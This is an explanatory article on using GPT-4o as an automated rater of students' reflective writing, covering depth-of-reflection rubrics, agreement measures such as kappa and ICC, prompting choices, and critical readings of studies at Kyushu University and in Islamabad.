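# GPT-4o as an automated rater of reflective writing: agreement with human coders, biases and drift

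## Reflective writing, scoring rubrics and how GPT-4o is used as a rater

In reflective writing, a person examines an experience, what they made of it and what they will do differently. Courses in medicine, teaching and engineering assign a lot of it, and teachers usually mark it with a rubric, a set of written criteria for each score. Marking is slow, and trained people often disagree about the scores. Some researchers and teachers have therefore given the job to GPT-4o, a large language model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and withdrew from its ChatGPT app in February 2026. A person or model that assigns scores is called a rater, and a human rater who sorts texts into categories is also called a coder.

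Reflective writing is meant to help professionals improve. Clinicians act on a mental picture of the situation in front of them. *The reliability characteristics of the REFLECT rubric for assessing reflective capacity* (Grierson, Winemaker and colleagues, 2020) describes reflection as deliberate thinking that makes this picture explicit, so that it can inform the next encounter. Formats vary a lot. Medical students may write a personal story about a patient. The software engineering students in *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (Minish, Galster and Gilson, 2026) answered three questions every week of a team project: what they did well, what they did less well, and what they would do differently.

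What teachers mostly want to score is depth, meaning how far the writer gets beyond reporting what happened. An invented example shows the idea. A physiotherapy student on a placement writes:

> On Tuesday I showed Mr K. four knee exercises and gave him the leaflet. He nodded all the way through. When he came back a week later he had not done any of them, and my supervisor went over them again.

This is a report, and on most scales it earns the lowest score. Suppose the student goes on:

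> I think I went too fast. I was worried about running over time, so I never checked whether he had understood. Next time I will ask the patient to show me each exercise before he leaves.

Now there is a reason and a plan, though everything comes from the student's own point of view. A rater would probably move the piece up one level. Suppose instead that the student had continued like this:

> I took the nodding for a yes. Then my supervisor asked him about his mornings, and it turned out he looks after his wife until noon. He may have understood me perfectly and seen no way to fit the exercises in. I had treated it as a problem of explaining well, which is how we are taught to see it. Next time I will ask about his day before I choose the exercises.

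Here the student weighs a rival explanation, considers the visit from the patient's side and questions a habit from their own training. This reaches the third level on most scales. Some raters would score it higher because of the remark about how students are taught, while others would find that remark too brief to count. Raters often disagree about reflections in this way.

### Schemes for judging depth

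Hatton and Smith published one of the best-known scales in 1995, which they based on a study of student teachers' writing, according to *Dealing with insecurity*. The University of South Australia's *Levels of Reflection* summarises its four levels. Descriptive writing reports events and does not count as reflection. Descriptive reflection is still mostly description, with some deeper consideration but little sense of other viewpoints. In dialogic reflection, the writer steps back, thinks the events over and considers other explanations. In critical reflection, the writer also recognises that events look different from different positions, and that social and political circumstances shape those positions. Because neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart, UHI's *A framework for reflective writing*, a university teaching guide, reduces the four levels to three.

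David Kember and colleagues also use four categories but define them differently. *A four-category scheme for coding and assessing the level of reflection* (Kember, McKay and colleagues, 2008) lists habitual action (or non-reflection), understanding, reflection and critical reflection, and allows raters to place a text between two categories. York University's *Four Levels of Reflection* (2015) defines habitual action as following steps without really understanding them. A writer at the level of understanding grasps an idea without connecting it to personal experience. A score of 2 therefore counts as reflection on Hatton and Smith's scale but not on Kember's. The two schemes are also confused in practice. Soeselo, Yolanda and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Professionalism*, scored the reflections of Indonesian surgical residents on what they call Kember's framework, but the four level names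 they list are Hatton and Smith's. Prompting a model with only a framework's name risks the same confusion, which writing out the definitions avoids.

Gibbs' reflective cycle often appears beside these scales, but it is a guide for structuring learning from experience. Graham Gibbs devised it in 1988 with six stages: description, feelings, evaluation, analysis, conclusion and action plan. A text can cover all six and still be shallow. The University of Edinburgh's *Gibbs' Reflective Cycle* includes a worked example that completes each stage in a few sentences. Soeselo and colleagues used Gibbs' stages to guide the residents' writing and a separate four-level scale to score its depth.

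The REFLECT rubric, which Wald and colleagues at Brown University published in 2012 for medical education, has raters judge the spectrum of the writing, the writer's presence in it, the description of the troubling issue or dilemma, attention to emotions, and the meaning the writer draws from the experience. Raters assign each of these five criteria one of four levels, from non-reflective to critically reflective, and must justify each choice in writing. Minish and colleagues don't use levels. Their raters mark whether each of eight indicators is present, including feelings, reasoning, perspective, hindsight and future intention. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Before Action*, call the range of such angles the breadth of a reflection, as opposed to its depth. A reflection can therefore contain many of the indicators while saying very little about any of them.

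Depth of reflection is also separate from the quality of the prose. In the last version of the physiotherapy story, the student would still have considered the patient's side even if every other word were misspelled, and better prose would not make the opening report reflective. Some rubrics combine the two in one total. *The application of heterogeneous cluster grouping to reflective writing* describes a rubric with six criteria worth up to five points each, including "language & conventions" and depth of reflection on personal growth. A fluent, well-organised but shallow text can get a respectable total on such a rubric. This complicates studies of automated scoring, since a model could match the human totals partly by measuring writing quality.

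### Measuring agreement between raters

Nearly every claim about GPT-4o as a rater is expressed as a measure of how closely its scores match human scores. The simplest measure is exact match, the share of texts to which two raters give the same score. It is easy to understand, but chance can easily inflate it because it does not correct for scores that match by chance.

Suppose two raters sort 100 reflections into "reflective" and "not reflective", with these results:

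| | Rater B: reflective | Rater B: not reflective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: reflective | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A: not reflective | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 texts, which sounds good. But each rater calls 80% of all texts reflective. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "reflective" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of texts and "not reflective" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance alone would thus produce 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters actually filled:

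kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the same raters had split the labels evenly, agreeing on 40 reflective and 40 unreflective texts, the exact match would still be 80% but kappa would be 0.6. A rater who called every text reflective would match rater A 80% of the time with a kappa of 0.

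Lopsided classes like this are common. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, used GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, to code 2,988 short essays from an Estonian university course. The model classified 94% of them as descriptive reflection, so a program that gave every essay that label would match its codes 94% of the time.

Plain kappa penalizes a near miss as heavily as a large one, which is harsh when the levels are ordered. Weighted kappa penalizes larger misses more. In the quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so on a four-level scale a one-level miss gets a ninth of the penalty of a three-level miss. A rater who is often one level off but rarely more can therefore have a high quadratic weighted kappa and a mediocre rate of exact agreement, so both numbers are worth looking at.

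Krippendorff's alpha applies the same logic to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two raters, ordered scales and missing scores, so it is convenient when several coders have each read only part of a collection. Minish and colleagues use thresholds from Krippendorff, under which values above 0.8 indicate reliable coding, values from 0.67 to 0.8 support tentative conclusions, and lower values are poor.

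The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts rather than from the rating process. Grierson and colleagues use common labels for it, calling an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. Some studies report the ICC for a single rater and others the ICC for the average of a panel, which is more reliable because raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other. If one rater's ICC is r, the ICC for the average of k similar raters is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Raters with a single-rater ICC of 0.45, which is poor, would reach about 0.80 as a panel of five. *Does the Medium Matter?*, a comparison of reflections on social media with private essays, reports the panel ICC for its five faculty raters. Comparing such a figure with the ICC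 for a single run of a model would unfairly favor the human raters.

Correlation shows only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a model scores every text exactly one level higher than a human does, the correlation is 1 even though none of the scores match. Correlation therefore does not detect severity or leniency, a rater's tendency to score consistently lower or higher than others. This may not matter for ranking texts, but it does matter for deciding who passes.

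### How far people agree

Researchers judge a model against human scores, so the reliability of those scores matters as much as the model's. Human scores of reflective writing often have low reliability.

When Wald and colleagues developed REFLECT, they reported a single-rater ICC of 0.632, with values from 0.376 to 0.748 across the rounds of development. Grierson and colleagues tried to reproduce this at McMaster University in Canada. They recruited five educators, each with more than five years' experience of teaching reflective writing, and gave them a two-hour workshop with two practice texts and a discussion. The five then scored 30 pieces about self-care, half by first-year medical students and half by experienced family physicians, with two raters for each piece. The ICC was 0.448 for the overall rating and ranged from 0.350 for attention to emotions to 0.452 for the description of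 the dilemma, all of which are poor. Scores bunched in the middle of a scale can depress an ICC, but that does not obviously explain these results, because the raters used all four levels.

The Brown team had spent a year revising REFLECT and testing it on student texts. Grierson and colleagues suspect that its raters developed a shared understanding of the criteria during that time, which readers of the published rubric don't have. If so, the 0.632 depends on that particular group of raters, and the rubric alone, which is all a model gets in a prompt, may produce a lower figure.

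*MaReS (Magdeburg Reflective Writing Scoring Rubric for Feedback)* (Ramspott, Sonntag and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a new German rubric. Three raters applied its twelve items, each scored on a three-point scale, to 25 essays by veterinary students. Agreement was acceptable on five items, which a shallow essay can also satisfy: general comprehensibility, reference to the assignment, description of the situation, description of one's own emotions and selection of external sources. Agreement was low on the other seven, which cover most of what makes an essay reflective, including explaining those emotions, describing the other person's perspective, relating it to one's own and planning what to do next.

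These results may slightly overstate how well raters agree when using the rubric, because the team used free-marginal kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. The more common Fleiss' kappa is always equal to or lower than free-marginal kappa on the same ratings. The team's raters agreed even less when using REFLECT, where no criterion scored above 0.38, although they were German speakers using an English tool after practising on one essay.

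Rating also took time. Raters using the Magdeburg rubric spent an average of 13.9 minutes per essay, with individual averages ranging from 6.7 to 28.5 minutes. Ramspott and colleagues mention that some medical and veterinary faculties in German-speaking countries admit up to 870 students a year. At the average pace, one rater would need about 200 hours to rate one essay from each of them, which makes an automated rater appealing.

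Human raters can agree more closely than this. Kember and colleagues reported "very good agreement" among four assessors. In *Measuring deliberate reflection in residents*, two raters using a modified REFLECT rubric reached a weighted kappa of 0.85, taking about ten minutes per response. In *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent LLM Strategies for Automated Student Reflection Assessment* (2025), three raters used a decision tree to score course reflections from 0 to 3 and reached an alpha of 0.84. *Capturing Reflections for Personal and Professional Development in Medical Education* reported an ICC of 0.88 with an adapted REFLECT rubric, but that figure is for the mean of three raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it corresponds to roughly 0.71 for a single rater, which is decent but much less striking.

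Joint practice seems to explain a good part of the difference. Minish and colleagues had three annotators label 100 student responses, discuss every disagreement, rewrite the guidelines and label another 100. Alpha for the eight indicators ranged from 0.33 to 0.96 in the first round and from 0.68 to 0.89 in the second. Perspective, whether the writer considers someone else's point of view, was the weakest indicator both times but improved the most. Ramspott and colleagues cite another team that trained its REFLECT raters for six hours, until their reliability reached at least 0.8, before collecting data.

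Better instructions may not remove all of the disagreement. In *Determining the level of reflective thinking*, an earlier study that Kember's scheme builds on, eight judges coded student journals. They disagreed mainly because they interpreted the students' words differently, not because the guidelines were imprecise. Part of the problem is that the field defines reflection inconsistently and has no settled standard for when a reflection is adequate, as Koole, Dornan and colleagues (2011) found in *Factors confounding the assessment of reflection*.

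All this limits what a comparison with humans can show. The overall ICC in the REFLECT replication, for example, was 0.448. If the raters' errors are random, two raters would correlate with each other at around 0.45, and any one rater would correlate at about √0.448, or 0.67, with the average of an unlimited number of such raters. Even a model that reproduced that average perfectly would correlate at only 0.67 with any one rater. So a model that correlates modestly with a single human may be very good, while a model that does as well as a second human may not be very accurate. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how well the humans agreed with one another on the same texts.

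### Turning GPT-4o into a rater

Researchers usually use GPT-4o as a rater without training it. They send the model a prompt, and it returns a score. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on human-scored examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

The prompt begins with the task and the rubric. Karjus and colleagues publish a full example, though they wrote it for GPT-5.4. It describes the students' assignment, lists the four Hatton–Smith levels with a one-line definition of each, and ends with a rule for doubtful cases: "If uncertain, choose the lower level." That rule makes the coding more predictable but also somewhat more severe, so a human who gave students the benefit of the doubt would disagree with the model. Minish and colleagues gave two smaller models, which anyone can download, everything the human annotators had received,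 including typical phrases for each indicator, and instructed the models to consider only what the text explicitly contained.

The student's text comes next, preferably between clear markers so that the model does not confuse it with the instructions. The researcher may include a few scored examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting). Examples can show where a boundary lies better than a definition does, but the model may also pick up their accidental features, such as length. Adding examples does not always help. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* reports a 2025 demonstration in which the older GPT-4 scored 1,581 responses from the TOEFL, GRE and Praxis tests. The prompt contained the question, the rubric and the response but no examples, and later experiments with examples brought no large improvement.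 This finding from test responses may not apply to reflective writing.

The prompt also specifies the format of the answer. Researchers often ask for JSON, a text format with named fields that other programs can read, so that they can load thousands of scores straight into a spreadsheet. Many also ask the model to justify its score. The justification can influence the score only if it comes first, because the model writes its answer from left to right.

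Temperature controls how a language model picks the next piece of text from the probabilities it calculates for every option. If the model gives a reflection a 60% probability of scoring 2 and a 40% probability of scoring 3, then at temperature 1 it will print a 2 in about six runs out of ten. At temperature 0.5, the probability of a 2 rises to roughly 69%. At temperature 0, the model takes the most likely option and should print a 2 every time, though in practice hosted models can still vary slightly between identical requests. Most scoring studies choose a low temperature so that others can repeat the work, but this makes a borderline text look as clear-cut as an easy one.

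Researchers can recover that information by scoring each text several times at a temperature above 0 and taking the average or the most frequent score. In the example above, the average over many runs would approach 2.4, which at least shows that the text sits between two levels. More runs cost more money, and they cannot correct an error that the model makes every time.

All of this requires some control over the model, which depends on how the user accesses it. Through the API, the interface that lets a program send requests to OpenAI's servers, researchers can set the temperature, name a snapshot (a dated, fixed version of the model) and score every text in a fresh request. A teacher who pastes essays into the ChatGPT window has much less control. OpenAI chooses the settings and adds its own instructions, and the version behind the displayed model name can change. If the teacher pastes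 thirty essays into one conversation, the earlier ones remain part of the model's input and may affect the later scores. In the Estonian course, students collected feedback from chatbots they chose themselves. Karjus and colleagues could later work out which service most of them had used, but not the exact version, the settings or the hidden instructions. Both the API and the ChatGPT window send the texts to an outside company. Because student reflections can be so personal, Minish and colleagues avoided this by running their models on their own computer.

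### Consistency, agreement and validity

"Reliable" gets used for several different properties of an automated rater, and it helps to keep them apart.

Consistency means that the same rater gives the same text the same score on another occasion. Models at low temperature tend to be consistent, but this is the easiest property for a rater to achieve, since even a program that gives every essay a 2 is perfectly consistent.

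Agreement means that the model's scores match those of humans, but the result can depend heavily on how they are compared. When two of the Estonian researchers independently coded the depth of 25 essays, they chose the same level for 64% of them. GPT-5.4 reached 84%, but that figure counts a match with either human. The model had two chances to match wherever the humans differed, so the numbers do not show that it outperformed them. A fairer test is to check whether adding the model to the panel lowers agreement. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) did this for GPT-4o with students' written answers in a science task. Alpha was 0.740 among the humans alone and 0.752 with the model included. Another option is to compare the model's score with the full range of human scores. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), four people marked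 ten physics answers, and their marks for one student ran from 9 to 14. GPT-4o gave 13, which is well within that range, but so wide a range would include many possible marks.

Validity is the extent to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what it is supposed to measure. It depends on how the scores are used, not on the rubric alone. Ramspott and colleagues explain that nobody can declare a rubric valid once and for all, only gather more or less support for a particular interpretation in a particular setting. A model can score consistently and agree closely with humans even when both are responding to fluent prose rather than to reflection. Scores can also describe the text correctly but mislead about the student. *Through the looking glass*, a review of reflective practice in dentistry, reports that students censor themselves when they expect an assessor to take what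 they write badly. Grierson and colleagues doubt that anyone should score written reflections at all. They argue that a rubric encourages students to write for the score, and that the text is better used to start a conversation with a teacher. In the Estonian course, AI-detection software classified 51% of the essays coded as dialogic or critical reflection as likely machine-generated. A high depth score for one of those essays may describe the text accurately without reflecting the student's own thinking.

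One essay may also reveal too little about a student, even when raters agree on its score. In *Using video-cases to assess student reflection*, the raters agreed well (alpha = 0.88), but the analysis suggested that a dependable score would take three or four cases for each fourth-year medical student and at least six for each fifth-year. Ramspott and colleagues cite a higher estimate from Moniz and colleagues of about 14 pieces of writing per student, each scored by four or five raters. GPT-4o could provide the extra ratings at low cost, but students would still have to write the 14 pieces.

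## Weekly course reflections at Kyushu University

Students in an information science course at Kyushu University in Japan write a reflection after each of 14 weekly lectures. Gen Li and colleagues collected 5,278 reflections written by 377 students over three terms and had GPT-4o score them. *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent LLM Strategies for Automated Student Reflection Assessment* compares four ways of prompting the model and then uses its scores to predict the students' grades.

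The weekly question, in Japanese, asked students to explain the lecture's main concepts in their own words, describe what they had understood and could now apply, and add any other thoughts. Li and colleagues scored the answers with a rubric that Muhsin Menekse and colleagues had used in 2011 for engineering students' daily reflections:

| Score | Label | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No reflection, or one unrelated to the course |
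| 1 | Vague | Broad concepts with little or no explanation |
| 2 | General | More than broad concepts, but no depth or specific details |
| 3 | Specific | A highly detailed text that shows deep understanding and engagement |

For example, a student who wrote only "today was about encryption" would get a 1. Adding that encryption keeps messages private would probably raise the score to a 2. The student would get a 3 for explaining why RSA, a common encryption method, needs one key to lock a message and another to open it.

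The rubric comes with a decision tree of yes/no questions, in which each answer leads either to a score or to another question. *Lessons Learned in Assessing Student Reflections with LLMs* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) uses a closely related rubric with scores from 1 to 4. The score depends on whether the student raises any point, whether the point concerns course content rather than something like homework, and whether it includes specific details.

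### One call or a decision tree

In the simpler setup, GPT-4o received the four descriptions and a reflection and returned a score in a single call. In the other, several calls worked through the tree, each answering one question. Li and colleagues tested both setups with and without examples. The examples for the single call were scored reflections, one for each level, while each call in the tree got sample reflections with the correct yes-or-no answer to its question.

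Two research assistants and a professor scored all the reflections from Term 1, which had 107 students and therefore 1,498 entries. This table shows how often GPT-4o gave the same score as the humans, with the standard deviation across the 14 weeks in percentage points:

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 74.9% (± 3.96) | 82.8% (± 3.63) |
| Decision tree | 75.7% (± 2.74) | 79.5% (± 2.77) |

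Adding examples raised the single call's score by 7.9 points, or about 118 reflections, and the tree's by 3.8 points. Li and colleagues recommend the tree when no examples are available, but its lead in that case is only 0.8 points, or about 12 of 1,498 reflections, which is too few to show that it works better.

The examples probably helped because the written criteria leave so much open. A general reflection "lacks depth or specific details", but the criteria don't specify how much detail is enough. A scored example shows the model how much is enough for this particular course. Li and colleagues suggest that the single call gained more because it could use the examples while judging the reflection as a whole, whereas the tree has to combine decisions from several calls. In the tree, one wrong answer can also send a reflection down the wrong branch. If a reflection has to pass three questions,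 and the model gets each one right 93% of the time, it will reach the right score only about 80% of the time (0.93³), assuming the errors are independent.

The tree's match rate did vary less from week to week, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that its explicit steps make it more stable. This is plausible, since the model's standards are less likely to shift on a narrow yes/no question when the lectures move from encryption to data structures. But the difference could easily be due to chance. Each week has only 107 reflections, so a rater with a constant true match rate of 80% would still show a standard deviation of about 3.9 points from sampling alone. The single call's match rate varied by about that much, so sampling may explain all of its week-to-week variation.

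### When examples help

The benefit of examples seems to depend on which ones the researchers choose. Elaraby and Litman tested three small open models on about 17,500 reflections from American science and engineering courses. Without examples, the best model, Mistral 8B, reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.595 with the human scores. A fixed set of examples lowered this to 0.522, and random examples also lowered it. Three examples chosen for their similarity to the reflection being scored raised it to 0.624, but ten such examples lowered it to 0.575.

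Those examples came from different courses than the test reflections. Li and colleagues don't say where theirs came from. If they took them from the Kyushu course, the examples would have closely resembled the texts GPT-4o had to score, which might explain why a fixed set worked so well. Elaraby and Litman also misread the Kyushu study when they cite it as evidence that several models voting do better than one. The calls in the tree answer different questions and don't vote, and the single call with examples had the highest match rate.

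The ranking of the two setups may not carry over to other kinds of writing. Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, had GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, score 450 argumentative essays by American school students. They compared a single call with a system in which three calls judged content, structure and language and a fourth set the final score. Twelve examples improved both setups, and with them the four-call system matched the human score on 57.1% of essays, slightly more than the single call's 54.0%.

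Clearer definitions can help in some of the same ways as examples. In *LLM Use to Evaluate Student Weekly Reflections in First Year Design Class*, Chin, Van Den Einde and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, at the University of California, San Diego. At first the model mostly gave scores between 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, particularly where the rubric didn't distinguish neighboring levels clearly. For reflection quality, level 4 was "substantive and insightful" and level 5 was "highly substantive and insightful". After the researchers rewrote the levels to state what separates them, such as specific examples and connections to earlier weeks, the model's scores moved much closer to the human ones.

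### How good is an 82.8% match?

Li and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8386 among the three human raters and an exact match of 82.8% between the humans and GPT-4o. The two figures can't be compared because only alpha corrects for chance agreement. They therefore don't show that GPT-4o agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

Converting the exact match to kappa would require knowing how often each score occurred, which Li and colleagues don't report. One realistic guess comes from Zhong, Elaraby and colleagues (2024), in *ReflectSumm*, the collection that Elaraby and Litman used. Human raters there gave 52.5% of reflections a 3 and 22.6% a 4, with the rest split between the two lowest levels. That spread gives a chance agreement of 36%, and the figure would be higher if one score dominated:

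| Chance agreement | Situation that would produce it | Kappa for 74.9% | Kappa for 82.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | Scores spread as in ReflectSumm | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 50% | About 68% of texts get the same score | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 70% | About 83% of texts get the same score | 0.16 | 0.43 |

The best Kyushu result could be good or mediocre. ReflectSumm covers 24 courses, while the Kyushu students all answered one question about one course, so their scores may have varied less.

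If the alpha of 0.8386 counted every mismatch equally, two human raters would have given the same score roughly 90% to 95% of the time over this range of chance agreement, and GPT-4o would be clearly worse than a second human. If the alpha gave partial credit for near misses, the humans' exact match rate could have been lower. Li and colleagues don't say which version they used, and they don't report the humans' exact match rate, which would have settled the question.

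Missing reflections may have inflated both figures. The total of 5,278 is 377 × 14, so the dataset has an entry for every student in every week. Li and colleagues write that each student provided 14 responses, which would mean that nobody skipped a week in three terms, not even the 35 students who finished with an E. Alternatively, the data may include missing reflections as zeros, since the rubric gives a 0 when there is no reflection. Humans and GPT-4o would easily agree on those zeros. If 10% of the Term 1 entries were blank, the match rate on actual texts would be about 81%, and if 20% were blank, it would be 78.5%.

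Exact match also doesn't measure the size of the errors. In Idowu and Almasoud's essay study, examples raised the single call's exact match by only 4.9 points but raised its weighted kappa from 0.57 to 0.72, a much larger improvement. Li and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4o's misses were mostly one level off, or whether it tended to score too high or too low.

Similar percentages can also reflect very different standards of agreement. Chin and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini came within one point of the average human score 82.7% of the time. On their five-point scale, a rater who always gave a 3 would meet that standard whenever the human average was between 2 and 4.

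*Scaling Equitable Reflection Assessment in Education via Large Language Models* (Zhang and Luo, 2025), a smaller study of GPT-4o, does report chance-corrected agreement, with less impressive results. GPT-4o scored 84 reflections from an AI literacy program on four criteria, each from 0 to 3, without being shown examples. Its overall weighted kappa with the majority vote of three human graders was 0.459. The ICC was 0.410 between the model and the majority vote, compared with 0.573 among the humans. Matching a majority vote should be easier than matching one person, so GPT-4o probably did worse than another human would have. However, the sample is small, and agreement among the humans varied widely.

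### Predicting grades

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o's scores could predict how students did in the course. They trained prediction models on the 281 students in Terms 1 and 2 and tested them on the 96 students in Term 3. One task was to identify at-risk students, defined as those who ended up with a C, D or E. The best model was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which used the weekly scores from the single call with examples. It classified 79.3% of students correctly. A text classifier based on BERT, an older language model, used the text of the reflections instead and reached 69.8%. In predicting the exact grade from A to E, the best score-based model reached 55.5% and the text classifier 46.9%.

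These results are better than guessing. Calling every student "not at risk" would have been right for 56% of the Term 3 students, and giving everyone a B would have been right for 39%. The scores contain some information about later grades, so they could help a teacher find students who need support early.

This is weaker evidence that GPT-4o scores reflections well. The difference between 79.3% and 69.8% is about nine students in a single term. The text classifier also had a harder task, because it had to learn which features of the raw text matter from only 281 students, while the other models received 14 ready-made numbers for each student. A more informative test would have compared GPT-4o's scores with simple measures, such as the length of each reflection and whether the student submitted one.

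Whether students submit their reflections may matter a lot for predicting grades. Menekse, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Reflection-Informed Learning and Instruction in an Introductory Physics Course*, studied 94 students who could submit reflections after each of 27 lectures. The number of reflections predicted a student's final score, but their specificity, which a program rated on a similar four-level scale, did not. The relationship was weak, and a sample of 94 could miss a modest effect of specificity. Still, if the Kyushu data count missing reflections as zeros, the weekly scores also record who stopped submitting them. A model could use that to predict grades even if GPT-4o judged the texts poorly.

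Better agreement with humans didn't always improve predictions. Examples raised the tree's match rate with human coders from 75.7% to 79.5%, but the LSTM's accuracy at identifying at-risk students fell from 76.7% to 75.0% when it used those scores. The drop amounts to one or two students, so this test is too coarse to show which rater is better.

### What the rubric rewards

The Kyushu rubric rewards specific accounts of course content, which is a much narrower goal than critical reflection. A student could get a 3 for a detailed explanation of RSA without examining their own learning. Another might write that they had been memorizing procedures because they were embarrassed to ask questions, and had decided to join a study group. That is much closer to what Hatton and Smith or Kember mean by reflection, but it could get a 0 or a 1 because it includes so little about the lecture. Elaraby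 and Litman show a reflection to which a human rater gave the top score on the related 1-to-4 rubric. Its full text is "Finding the right problem to address."

Specific details are also easier to spot than a change in perspective, which was the indicator Minish and colleagues' annotators agreed on least. A high match rate on this rubric therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o could apply a critical-reflection scale equally well. The focus on content also makes the grade predictions less surprising, since a student who can explain the week's concepts in detail already knows some of what the final exam covers.

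The Kyushu group has since tried to measure how well students judge their own understanding. In *異種グラフを用いた知識モニタリング推定とメタ認知適応型学習支援*, 李, 陳 and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the concepts that 684 information science students said they did or did not understand, then compared these claims with the students' quiz answers. A student who claims to understand encryption but gets the question on it wrong counts as overconfident, no matter how detailed the reflection is.

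## Medical students' reflective essays in Islamabad

Third-year students in a dermatology course at Islamic International Medical College in Islamabad wrote 500-word reflections on diagnosing scabies, a skin infestation caused by mites. In *Beyond Red Pen*, Faysal, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's marks for 57 of these essays with marks from three faculty members. The marks correlated at about 0.7 on each of two scores and 0.99 on the total, and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT is a reliable complement to human marking. But the published totals contain an arithmetic error, and the other two correlations are weaker evidence than they seem.

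### How the essays got their marks

All 120 students in the year did the assignment. Faysal and colleagues took every second essay and dropped three incomplete ones. Each essay got two marks out of 10, one for clinical reasoning and one for its use of Gibbs' reflective cycle.

The clinical reasoning rubric has four levels, worth 10, 7.5, 5 and 2.5 points. Students reach the top level if they identify all the classic signs of scabies, such as the mites' burrows, and connect them with the patient's history, such as itching that gets worse at night. They get 2.5 points if they miss the key signs and confuse scabies with something like eczema. The rubric mostly tests dermatology, and a student could get full marks without examining their own part in the diagnosis. The Gibbs mark is closer to a measure of reflection, but neither mark measures how deeply the student reflects.

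Faysal and colleagues describe the model only as the paid version of "ChatGPT4", which could mean GPT-4o or the older GPT-4, since subscribers could choose either at the time. They tested prompts on five essays and settled on two short ones, each asking for a score out of 10, the first according to the rubric and the second for use of the Gibbs cycle. They call this training, but it involved no fine-tuning. They link to a single ChatGPT conversation, so the model may have scored all the essays in one chat.

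### Checking the totals

This table shows the published results, plus a last row that sums the averages of the two parts. The correlations are Spearman correlations, which compare how two raters rank the essays.

| | Faculty average | ChatGPT average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning (out of 10) | 7.46 | 7.72 | 0.68 |
| Use of Gibbs' cycle (out of 10) | 7.38 | 7.42 | 0.73 |
| Total, as published | 15.19 | 22.92 | 0.99 |
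| Total, from adding the two parts | 14.84 | 15.14 | unknown |

Two marks out of 10 can't add up to 22.92. The faculty total is also slightly too high, by 0.35.

The likeliest explanation is that someone added up the wrong columns in a spreadsheet. The faculty's clinical reasoning average plus ChatGPT's is 7.46 + 7.72 = 15.18, which matches the published faculty total of 15.19 apart from rounding. Adding ChatGPT's clinical reasoning average to that published total gives 22.91, which matches the published ChatGPT total of 22.92. If h is the faculty's clinical reasoning mark for an essay and c is ChatGPT's, the two totals would then be:

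published "faculty total" = h + c

published "ChatGPT total" = h + 2c

Neither total would include a Gibbs mark. This is an inference from the published averages, and only the original spreadsheet could confirm it, but it would also explain the correlation of 0.99. Both totals would contain the same two numbers, so they would almost inevitably rise and fall together. Given the published standard deviations for h and c (0.94 and 0.91) and the correlation of 0.68 between them, the totals should correlate at about 0.99. Even if the faculty and ChatGPT had disagreed so much that h and c were unrelated, the totals would still correlate at about 0.95.

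The totals' standard deviations fit as well. The formulas predict about 1.70 and 2.55, and the published values are 1.77 and 2.66.

When the parts are added correctly, ChatGPT was slightly lenient on average, by 0.30 marks out of 20. This was mostly because of the clinical reasoning marks. Faysal and colleagues report a larger gap between the totals and interpret it as a systematic difference in scale, with a very large effect size of 3.42.

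ChatGPT reportedly gave the higher mark on 44 essays and the faculty on 18, with five ties, but that makes 67 essays instead of 57. The numbers would add up if 44 were a misprint for 34. Either way, they don't fit the published totals, because if ChatGPT's total were the faculty total plus another mark, ChatGPT would have scored higher on every essay. The counts may therefore come from an earlier, correct set of totals. The table also gives a p-value of 1.38 for the correlation of the totals. A p-value can't exceed 1, so the figure is probably missing its exponent.

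### Correlation and wrong marks

Even a genuine correlation of 0.99 wouldn't show that ChatGPT gave the right marks. Suppose five students take an assignment marked out of 20, with a pass mark of 10. One model gives everyone three marks more than the teacher, and another gives everyone three marks less:

| Student | Teacher | Lenient model | Severe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 (fail) | 11 (pass) | 5 (fail) |
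| B | 9 (fail) | 12 (pass) | 6 (fail) |
| C | 11 (pass) | 14 (pass) | 8 (fail) |
| D | 13 (pass) | 16 (pass) | 10 (pass) |
| E | 16 (pass) | 19 (pass) | 13 (pass) |

Both models' marks correlate perfectly with the teacher's, but neither model gives any student the same mark as the teacher. The lenient model wrongly passes two students, and the severe one wrongly fails one.

A teacher who notices a constant error like this can easily correct it by adding or subtracting three marks. But no single adjustment can fix marks that are too high for some students and too low for others, and matching averages can hide such errors.

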